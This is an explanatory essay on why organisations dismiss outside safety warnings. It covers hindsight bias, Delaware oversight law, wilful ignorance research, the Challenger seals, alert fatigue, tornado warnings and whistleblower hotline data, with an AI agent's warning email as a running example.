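Because inquiries follow disasters, they can make dismissing warnings look much less reliable than it is. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are right. It dismisses 900 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones. More than 99% of its dismissals are correct, but if disasters follow the 5 mistakes, inquiries will examine only those. A reader of their reports might conclude that the agency should never have dismissed a warning. You can't tell from the disasters alone how many other warnings there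 were or how many of them were right. For that, you need the records of whistleblower schemes.

In the 1967 debate on Aberfan, the local MP, S. O. Davies, said that the tips still standing above the village were dangerous. The minister responsible, Richard Marsh, interrupted to say that he knew of no foundation for this, but promised to make further inquiries. Another MP quoted a Coal Board expert who had told the tribunal that one of those tips had a very low factor of safety, according to Hansard. The authorities removed the tips after a long campaign by residents. Davies may have been right, but no second slide happened to test his warning, so it is much less well known than Mrs Williams's.

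Knowing about a disaster also makes the earlier signs look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won also thought a Gurkha victory had been more likely. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still couldn't set it aside.

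Investigators know the outcome and can gather the evidence in one place, an advantage the officials they criticise did not have. Kotz's team collected about 3.7 million emails and could search the SEC's files for the word "Madoff". SEC staff had good reason to look hard at Madoff before he confessed, but the complaints arrived over 16 years, and two offices examined him at the same time without knowing it until he told one of them. Turner cautioned against using hindsight to judge decision-makers too harshly.

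Explanations of a disaster can also put too much weight on a single ignored letter. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* describes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's criticism that Turner's model is too mechanical and too centered on finding a broken component. Dekker thinks organizations more often drift into danger as they adapt to competing demands. If so, a better reply to the council's letters might not have made the Aberfan tips safe, because the Coal Board had no tipping policy.

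Given these objections, the cases can't be used to estimate how often outsiders are right or how often organizations wrongly dismiss them. The objections are weaker against criticism of how a particular warning was checked, because a check can be bad whatever the outcome. Asking Madoff himself for the records meant to verify his honesty would have been a poor test even if he had been honest. An engineer's claim to have inspected a tip he never visited would likewise have been poor evidence even if the tip had been safe.

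Evidence from the time can also show that a danger was visible without hindsight. Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked into Madoff before his confession and decided not to invest with him, based on the same warning signs that the SEC had. These firms could not demand his records. Some of them may have rejected honest funds on similar grounds, and no inquiry has counted those. But a firm that wrongly rejects an honest fund loses only an investment opportunity, whereas the SEC would have had to accuse a respected financier of fraud, or at least ask other institutions whether his trades were real.

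## Why reopening a signed-off decision is costly

The SEC's staff risked more by pursuing Madoff than by closing the file. Even competent and honest officials elsewhere face a similar imbalance once someone with authority has signed off on a decision. It comes partly from the law, partly from a common wish to avoid unwelcome facts, and partly from commitment to what the organization has already decided.

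### Relying on experts

Company directors can't test everything themselves, so the law lets them rely on people who can. Delaware's rules are especially important because most large American companies are incorporated there. Section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff or from outside experts. For an outside expert, the directors must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

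If the housing authority were a Delaware company, its directors could cite the laboratory's report in their defense after a fire. They could not rely on the AI agent's email in the same way, because the company did not choose the sender. Directors who stopped the work over a false alarm would probably not be liable either, since courts presume that directors make business decisions in good faith. But they would have to defend the decision without an expert's report to support it.

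CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) explains that directors seldom need Section 141(e) in court, because the business judgment presumption, company charter clauses and insurance often protect them already. A certificate is still useful outside court, because it gives a manager a simple answer for superiors, insurers and inquiries.

A director's protection for relying on a certificate depends on good faith, so a warning can weaken that protection before anyone knows whether the warning is right. A director who has read specific reasons to think the certificate covers different netting will find it harder to claim later that he trusted it.

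### The duty to respond to red flags

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under a rule from the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors are liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting major risks to them, or if they have one but consciously ignore the "red flags" it reports. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

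In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a lower court's dismissal of a *Caremark* claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. The company pointed to its compliance with food regulations, but the court held that this did not show that the directors themselves had any system for monitoring safety.

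The Delaware Court of Chancery reached a similar result in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), which followed the 737 MAX crashes. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found that shareholders had adequately alleged that Boeing's board set up no safety oversight before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. The parties settled for US$237.5 million, which went to the company, before the court decided whether the allegations were true. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their safety work in records that shareholders can obtain.

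A second Boeing case shows how much those records can help. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its four bolts to reach faulty rivets and had neither put them back nor recorded removing them. Shareholders sued again, citing dozens of reports that had warned the board about defects, inexperienced workers and poor record-keeping. Zurn (2026) dismissed the claims in August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. She agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and reasoned that regular reports about problems managers were working on could show that the oversight system was functioning.

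According to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, a warning now counts as a red flag only if it shows a clear need to act, the directors actually saw it, and it concerns misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Routine business risks do not qualify. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented Boeing in the case, emphasises the value of records of investigation and follow-up.

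Under the ruling, boards get credit for paying attention to a problem, whether or not it goes away. Boeing's safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, yet federal auditors alleged 97 breaches of the rules after the door plug accident.

Reading a warning can also create an obligation to act on it promptly. In *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 case about Regions Bank, a former in-house lawyer had sent the board a draft complaint about unlawful overdraft fees, for which the bank later paid US$191 million in penalties and compensation. Ducayet and Armbruster report in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* that the court treated the draft as a red flag. The board had hired outside lawyers to investigate, but that did not automatically clear the directors of bad faith if they failed to correct the problem promptly. Yim and his colleagues note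 that Delaware courts had usually regarded such complaints as mere accusations.

### Wilful blindness and unread warnings

An organization can't always escape liability by refusing to look. Courts treat "wilful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents. The lawyer's favourable opinion did not protect the company, because it had not told him about the copying.

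Few unsolicited warnings would meet those conditions. Someone who deletes an email unread has no belief about its contents. A manager who reads the careful sender's email should still put the risk at only about 20%, which is not "highly probable", so ignoring it would probably not be wilful blindness. On the earlier figures, however, a test was worthwhile at any risk above 1.5%.

The rules therefore give organizations different incentives. A listed company that expects shareholders to examine how it handled a central risk has good reason to record a warning, investigate it and fix whatever it finds. An organization under less scrutiny may be legally safer if nobody senior sees the warning. It can choose not to publish a contact address for outsiders, or encourage staff to discuss awkward messages by telephone rather than in writing. It is unclear how many organizations do this deliberately.

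A duty to report hazards makes it riskier for a firm to avoid learning about them. Under Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must notify the product safety regulator within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a dangerous defect. A firm that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. Leaving complaints unread is a poor defence, because the regulator can treat a firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking reasonable care to check what people told it when it imposes civil penalties. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. The law covers only consumer products, so it would not apply to scaffold netting.

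### AI messages as legal notice

Courts have said little about warnings from AI systems. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis reported in May 2026, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk of any kind. An AI agent's message could in principle meet the conditions in the 2026 Boeing ruling, which concern what a warning contains and whether directors saw it. But it would be a weaker case than *Brewer*, where the board received a complaint directly from a lawyer who had worked at the bank.

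Companies also use AI to filter complaints before people read them. Pierluigi Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that AI leaves the *Caremark* standard unchanged but affects how directors can prove good faith. Directors can't consciously disregard a warning that never reached them. But if regulators or whistleblowers contradict the software's output, Matera thinks the disagreement may be a "secondary red flag" that the software is failing. On that view, a company whose filter had discarded several accurate warnings from outsiders would need to re-examine the filter once its directors found out. The software may also keep a log of each message it receives, which would make it harder for the company to deny receiving one.

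### The wish not to know

People also avoid unwelcome facts when nobody could sue them. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) demonstrated this with a game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One player chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for an anonymous partner, and $5 for each of them. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* reports that 74% of players chose the equal split when they could see all the amounts.

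In another version, players knew their own payoffs but not their partner's. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the partner with $1 or $5, and players could find out which for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without clicking. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people who behave fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

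Later experiments gave similar results. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the game and found that 40% avoided the information. Writing for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Vu reports that 55% of participants chose generously when the experimenters told them the consequences, but only 39% did when they could stay ignorant.

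Some participants may just have been distracted. Vu tested this and found that people who chose to see the information were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received it without asking. If distraction were the whole explanation, the two groups would have been equally generous. Grossman and Hua still think inattention and limited memory may account for a sizeable share of the ignorance.

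We can't infer from these games how many safety managers would avoid a test. The players risked a few dollars of a stranger's money, whereas a mistake about netting could kill people whom the manager has a duty to protect, which should make the manager more willing to look. But the players could learn the truth with one click, while a manager has to organise and pay for a test. The harm in the game also had a 50% chance of occurring, and Grossman and Hua report that people are more willing to stay ignorant when harm is unlikely.

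In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers also never precisely specified the theory behind the games. The paper distinguishes people's fear of looking bad, their sense of what others find acceptable, and the guilt they expect to feel. These influences could work differently in an office, where colleagues may share the blame or later discover that someone ignored a message.

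Epperson and Gerster's field study, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, found that wilful ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more intensively farmed meat at university canteens. People who preferred to avoid the information responded strongly when they received it, but the effect disappeared within two weeks. If managers react similarly, a warning that alarms them may have little influence a few weeks later unless someone has already ordered a test.

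Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, describe how the same wish operates in the workplace. Employees tell themselves that a problem is not their job or that asking about it would harm their careers, and groups reinforce these excuses. Hong Kong officials could easily have made such an excuse when they passed fire complaints between departments. Alvesson and his colleagues draw on existing research and their own long experience of organizations, so their account doesn't show how common the behaviour is. They also accept that some ignoring is necessary, because nobody can investigate everything.

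Small changes in procedure may affect whether people stay ignorant. In a 2014 experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, far fewer players stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and the number fell further when seeing it was the default. An unread email resembles the original game because the manager stays ignorant by doing nothing.

### The Challenger joint seals

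People who have made a decision often find it harder to abandon than newcomers do. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play executives dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it was doing badly gave that division about US$13 million in the next round. Those who had inherited the same bad choice gave the division about US$9 million. This was role-play, but it suggests that the person who signed off a decision may be a poor choice to review it.

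Organizations can also become committed gradually, through a series of reasonable-looking decisions. The best-known account is sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed every joint against hot gas. The design assumed the rings would not be damaged, but inspectors kept finding damaged rings in used boosters.

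| Flight | What engineers found | What they then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten about 0.05 inches into a first ring | Some erosion |
| February 1984 | Erosion in more than one joint | Erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.09 inches, because a ring with a slightly deeper cut had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring in two joints after unusually cold weather | Some leakage, because the second ring had held |
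| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.17 inches and failed | More flights, with a NASA manager waiving a formal launch restriction each time |

Vaughan argues that engineers and managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, mostly followed their own rules. After each surprise, they ran tests, calculated a margin and recorded why the next flight was an acceptable risk. They then used that record as the standard for judging the next surprise. Results that departed from the original design came to seem normal to insiders, a process she calls the "normalization of deviance."

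By 1985, anyone who called the shuttle's booster joints unsafe was questioning several years of decisions, each supported by data and signed off. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers objected that this was a new rule, and that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Some of the engineers said later that the meeting had required them to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

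Perrow criticised Vaughan for giving too much weight to culture and too little to power. He argued that managers under schedule pressure overrode engineers who knew better. Some strong evidence supports him. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. Neither man had come to see the leaks as normal. Vaughan discusses schedule pressure too, but she thinks people had absorbed it into their ordinary judgement. Her account seems to explain the early decisions to accept the leaks better than it explains the decision made on the night before the launch.

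Like the disaster inquiries, her study can't show how dangerous it usually is to accept an anomaly. But when a result exceeds the limit that justified earlier acceptances, there is a specific reason to reopen the decision. The erosion in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum, although it occurred in a different type of joint from the one that later destroyed *Challenger*. An outsider who compared the two numbers would have had no earlier approval of their own to defend.

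### What the manager stands to lose

The building safety manager in the netting example has an even simpler reason not to reopen her decision: a test will make trouble for her within weeks, whatever the result. If she orders one because of the careful sender's email, she has to find HK$20,000 and explain why she doubts a valid certificate. Four times out of five the netting will pass, and she may look as though she wasted the money. If it fails, she has to tell her superiors that the netting she signed off is flammable and find HK$500,000 to replace it.

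If she deletes the email, she will probably never hear of it again. By the earlier figures, the chance that a fire would reach the netting before the repairs ended was 1 in 1,000. With a 20% chance that the netting is flammable, the chance of both is 1 in 5,000. If ordering the test means one miserable week for her, a fire would have to be as bad for her as about 5,000 such weeks, or 96 years, before self-interest alone justified the test.

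The earlier calculation showed that the test is well worth its price to the authority and its tenants. Most managers presumably care about the tenants as well as their own careers, and some would order the test for that reason. Officials sometimes lose their posts over a disaster, as Hong Kong's housing secretary did when she resigned. But a penalty that depends on a disaster is too unlikely to affect most decisions. A reporting duty with a deadline has more influence, because a manager can break it even if no fire happens. Giving the email to a colleague who had not signed off the netting would also help, since a failed sample would not count against that colleague.

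## False alarms and alert fatigue

A manager who would lose nothing by reopening a decision may still ignore a warning because most earlier ones were wrong. Much of the research on this covers hospital software, which interrupts doctors thousands of times a year, and U.S. tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

### Why good detectors are usually wrong about rare dangers

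The share of warnings that are right (the positive predictive value) depends on the share of all cases that are dangerous (the base rate), the share of dangerous cases that set off a warning (the detection rate), and the share of safe cases that set one off (the false alarm rate).

positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

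Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 99,900 safe cases, which is 4,995. Only 90 of its 5,085 warnings are right, or 1.8%. The same detector does much better where danger is more common:

| Base rate | Correct warnings per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Positive predictive value |
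|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

Catching more of the dangers would barely help, because the false alarms come from the safe cases. At the lowest base rate, even if the detector caught all 100 dangers, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the original detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% instead of 5%.

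In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) assume that people who work with an alarm system learn roughly how often its alarms are correct, but not its detection and false alarm rates. If so, they can easily mistake a good detector of a rare danger for a bad one.

On the earlier netting figures, even a warning with a 1.8% chance of being right would justify a HK$20,000 test. But at that rate, the housing authority would pay for about 56 tests, costing more than HK$1.1 million in total, to find one danger, and its staff would see the other 55 tests come back clean.

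### Drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may react badly together, hospital software often shows a warning that the doctor can accept or override. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%, as cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

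Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides by the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It classified 68% of these overrides as appropriate. The rest included overrides involving drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%, and only five studies measured patient outcomes.

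An override can also mean that the doctor intends to check. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode roughly 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again.

The override rate is therefore a poor measure of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. It recommends looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A doctor who has always rejected a useless alert would not count as fatigued by that measure.

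### Overload or learned distrust

People who receive many warnings might stop responding because they have too little time or attention to judge each one, or because they have learned to distrust a source whose warnings are usually wrong. Deleting half the alerts at random would relieve the overload but not the distrust, since the remaining alerts would be wrong just as often.

Ancker and colleagues studied records from 2010 to 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centres. Each clinician typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. They accepted almost none of the drug alerts and roughly a fifth of the reminders.

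For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one, as in a drop from 20% to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so a heavy workload alone apparently did not cause the problem.

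If clinicians respond less to an alert the more they see it, acceptance should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and saw this pattern in only one. It was a flu vaccination reminder, and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians may already have distrusted the whole system. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

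Clinicians who overrode the first reminder about a patient overrode 88% of the later ones. This finding fits both explanations, because a repeated reminder takes up attention and also tends to give the clinician no new information.

The clinic data favour the overload explanation, though not decisively. The study was observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. The 2006 review also found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

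Laboratory experiments give better evidence of distrust because researchers can set how often an alarm is right. Manzey and colleagues had students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The students learned its reliability in practice and also saw the exact figures. In the first experiment, they had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ended up ignoring more than 90% of them. Ignoring them was a sensible way to maximise correct decisions, since the experiment penalised missing a fault no more than responding to a false alarm.

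In the second experiment, students could check each alarm in about eight seconds. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, no student ignored nearly all of their alarms. Students whose alarms were right only 10% of the time checked most of them and made the correct decision about 98% of the time. But because of the checks, students with unreliable alarms completed about a fifth less of their other work than in the first experiment.

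Students behaved much the same when checking an alarm took 14 seconds, but more of them obeyed alarms without checking when they had a third task to do. Distrust alone may therefore do little harm if people can check a warning easily, but overload can make them skip the check.

### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

Public warnings are a better test of distrust outside the laboratory, because few people receive enough of them to be overloaded. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,160 people in south-eastern US counties that had averaged only 13 tornado warnings in five years.

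*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 onwards in areas with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, after controlling for factors such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. But they did not observe whether people took shelter, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

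For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a severe storm what they had actually done. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

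The residents did not seem to know that their warnings were unreliable. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how people could learn to distrust warnings from errors they haven't noticed. Perhaps forecasters in some counties instead warn about more doubtful storms, which also look less frightening from the ground. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result and note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no effect of false alarms.

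Lim and colleagues also found that neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude. However, the false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, so the survey had few people who received reliable warnings to compare them with.

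Carnation, Washington, is an example of stronger distrust. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off a siren and a recorded message that the dam upstream had failed. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that this was the first of eight false alarms in four years. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. But the head of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared.

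People may forgive a false alarm more readily when it comes from a reasonable forecast than from a broken siren. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define a false alarm, 41% described a predicted event that did not happen, while 35% described a warning issued without good reason. The effort of responding may matter too, since sheltering at home from a tornado is much easier than evacuating a town.

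The evidence doesn't support a general rule that false alarms make people ignore real ones. False alarms probably make people respond less in some circumstances, but when the danger could kill them, people often keep responding to warnings that are usually wrong.

Missed dangers can also damage trust. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people paid for protection against extreme seasons. Those who received many false alarms paid for less protection than those with accurate forecasts, while those whose forecasts often missed a bad season paid for more, even when the forecast was for a safe season. They had learned to distrust safe forecasts, as a manager might learn to distrust certificates after several proved wrong.

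### Newer AI alerts for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Hospitals had widely adopted an older AI system, the Epic Sepsis Model, before it became a standard example of a poor alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that an independent evaluation found the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

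More recent reviews describe better results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) includes two randomised studies. One hospital combined a sepsis flag in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Among 598 emergency patients, the typical time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent slightly longer alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the typical wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

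Evidence that the alerts save lives is weaker. The TREWS system monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff responded to the alert within three hours. But staff chose which alerts to answer quickly, so those patients may have differed from the others in other ways. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) describes a study by Boussina and colleagues in which the death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital introduced an AI alert for nurses. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

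An accurate sepsis prediction does little for a patient if nobody acts on it, but most studies still measure only accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that just 3 of 11 studies examined what happened after staff received the alerts.

### What raises the response

Hospitals have tried several ways to get staff to respond to more of the alerts that matter.

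The simplest remedy for alert fatigue is to send fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen even if the pharmacists were no more attentive than before. If they accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts before the change, removing 500 that they always ignored would leave 70 accepted out of 500, which gives the same fall. Removing those alerts would still save time. When hospitals do not remove bad alerts, staff sometimes filter them out themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) describes studies in which nurses ignored alarms or hospitals switched them off.

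When alerts are ranked by severity, responses to each level can differ widely. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The severity label alone can't explain these differences, because the levels covered different kinds of error and doctors presumably had less freedom to refuse a mandatory alert.

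A severe label also loses its value if the software attaches it to too many harmless cases. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. Half of the alerts were for two kinds of blood thinner prescribed together. Pharmacists advised the doctor to reconsider in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79% of that advice. They may have trusted a colleague more than a program, but the pharmacists had also picked out the few cases they thought mattered.

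An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert, about checking the medicines of newly admitted patients, that appeared by mistake when an outpatient doctor opened the record. In the blood pressure study, some doctors overrode the alert because they thought the decision was another doctor's responsibility. The pharmacist message in the sepsis trial may have helped by bringing in a second person who could speed up treatment, although the trial did not test the message separately.

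Giving a specific reason probably helps too. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of them, far more than in most studies of drug alerts, and the rate stayed between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted about 96% of alerts for patients with no record of taking such a painkiller, but only 40% for patients with one. Doctors apparently treated earlier use without obvious harm as evidence against the alert. The study did not compare the same alert with and without its reason, so it can't show how much the explanation contributed.

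These remedies have rarely been tested on a large scale. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found that severity levels for alerts, required explanations for overrides, and AI filters that suppress unhelpful alerts had each shown promise only at single sites.

### How a stranger's message differs

A housing authority can't turn off an unknown AI agent's bad warnings or raise the threshold that triggers them, as a hospital can with its own alert software. The agent can also easily mark every message urgent. But once messages arrive, the authority can remove duplicates, rank the rest as described earlier, and send each one to somebody who can order a test.

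Hospital override rates are a poor guide to how often organizations will or should ignore outside warnings, because a doctor who overrides an alert often knows something the software doesn't, such as how the patient responded to the drug before. The building safety manager has no comparable knowledge of the netting beyond the March certificate.

Doctors can learn to distrust an alert system after seeing thousands of its alerts, but the manager has one email from a sender with no record. If she distrusts it, she is probably judging it by messages from other senders, so she may dismiss a careful agent's warning because of careless agents' mistakes. The comparison with alert overload is closer when an organization receives many warnings from strangers, as some software projects have with AI-written security reports.

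The agent's silence is also less informative. If a hospital's software checks every patient, the absence of an alert is some evidence that a patient is safe. The manager can't conclude the same about a building the agent hasn't mentioned, because she doesn't know whether the agent checked it.

The base-rate problem with rare dangers applies to both kinds of warning, and the value of an easy check probably does too. But Manzey's students needed only 8 to 14 seconds to check an alarm, while a laboratory test of the netting could take a week. Comparing a photograph with a purchase record is much closer to the students' task, provided the email identifies both.

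## What happens to reports from human whistleblowers

Disaster inquiries mostly study warnings that came true, but hotlines and regulators also keep records of warnings that had no result. Most of these records are about whistleblowers, people with inside access who report wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. The records give a rough idea of how often such reports are true and what effect they have. Surveys and court cases provide evidence about what happens to the whistleblowers.

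### How many reports investigators confirm

Many companies pay an outside firm to run a telephone hotline and web form for reports. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, from NAVEX, a firm that sells such systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median substantiation rate, the share of an organization's investigated reports found wholly or partly true, was 44%. The median was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous reports.

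The rate depends heavily on the subject. Across all the organizations' reports together, investigators confirmed these shares:

| Subject of report | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Health and safety | 64% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Health and safety made up only 6.6% of reports and product safety 0.7%, so the 44% figure mostly reflects other kinds of reports, such as disputes between colleagues. Safety reports may do better because an investigator can inspect a blocked fire exit, whereas judging discrimination often requires knowing what a manager was thinking.

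None of these percentages measures accuracy directly. The calculation leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose an organization receives 100 reports, confirms 35, rejects 45 and can't resolve the other 20. Its substantiation rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%, but the share of all 100 reports that were true could be anywhere from 35% to 55%, even if every decision was correct.

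The decisions also depend on who makes them. A tenth of organizations confirmed 8% of their reports or fewer, and another tenth confirmed at least 83%. Employees probably don't differ that much in honesty, so some of the gap must come from the kinds of report each organization receives and how hard it investigates them. The low figure for retaliation is especially hard to interpret because the employer is judging whether its own managers punished someone.

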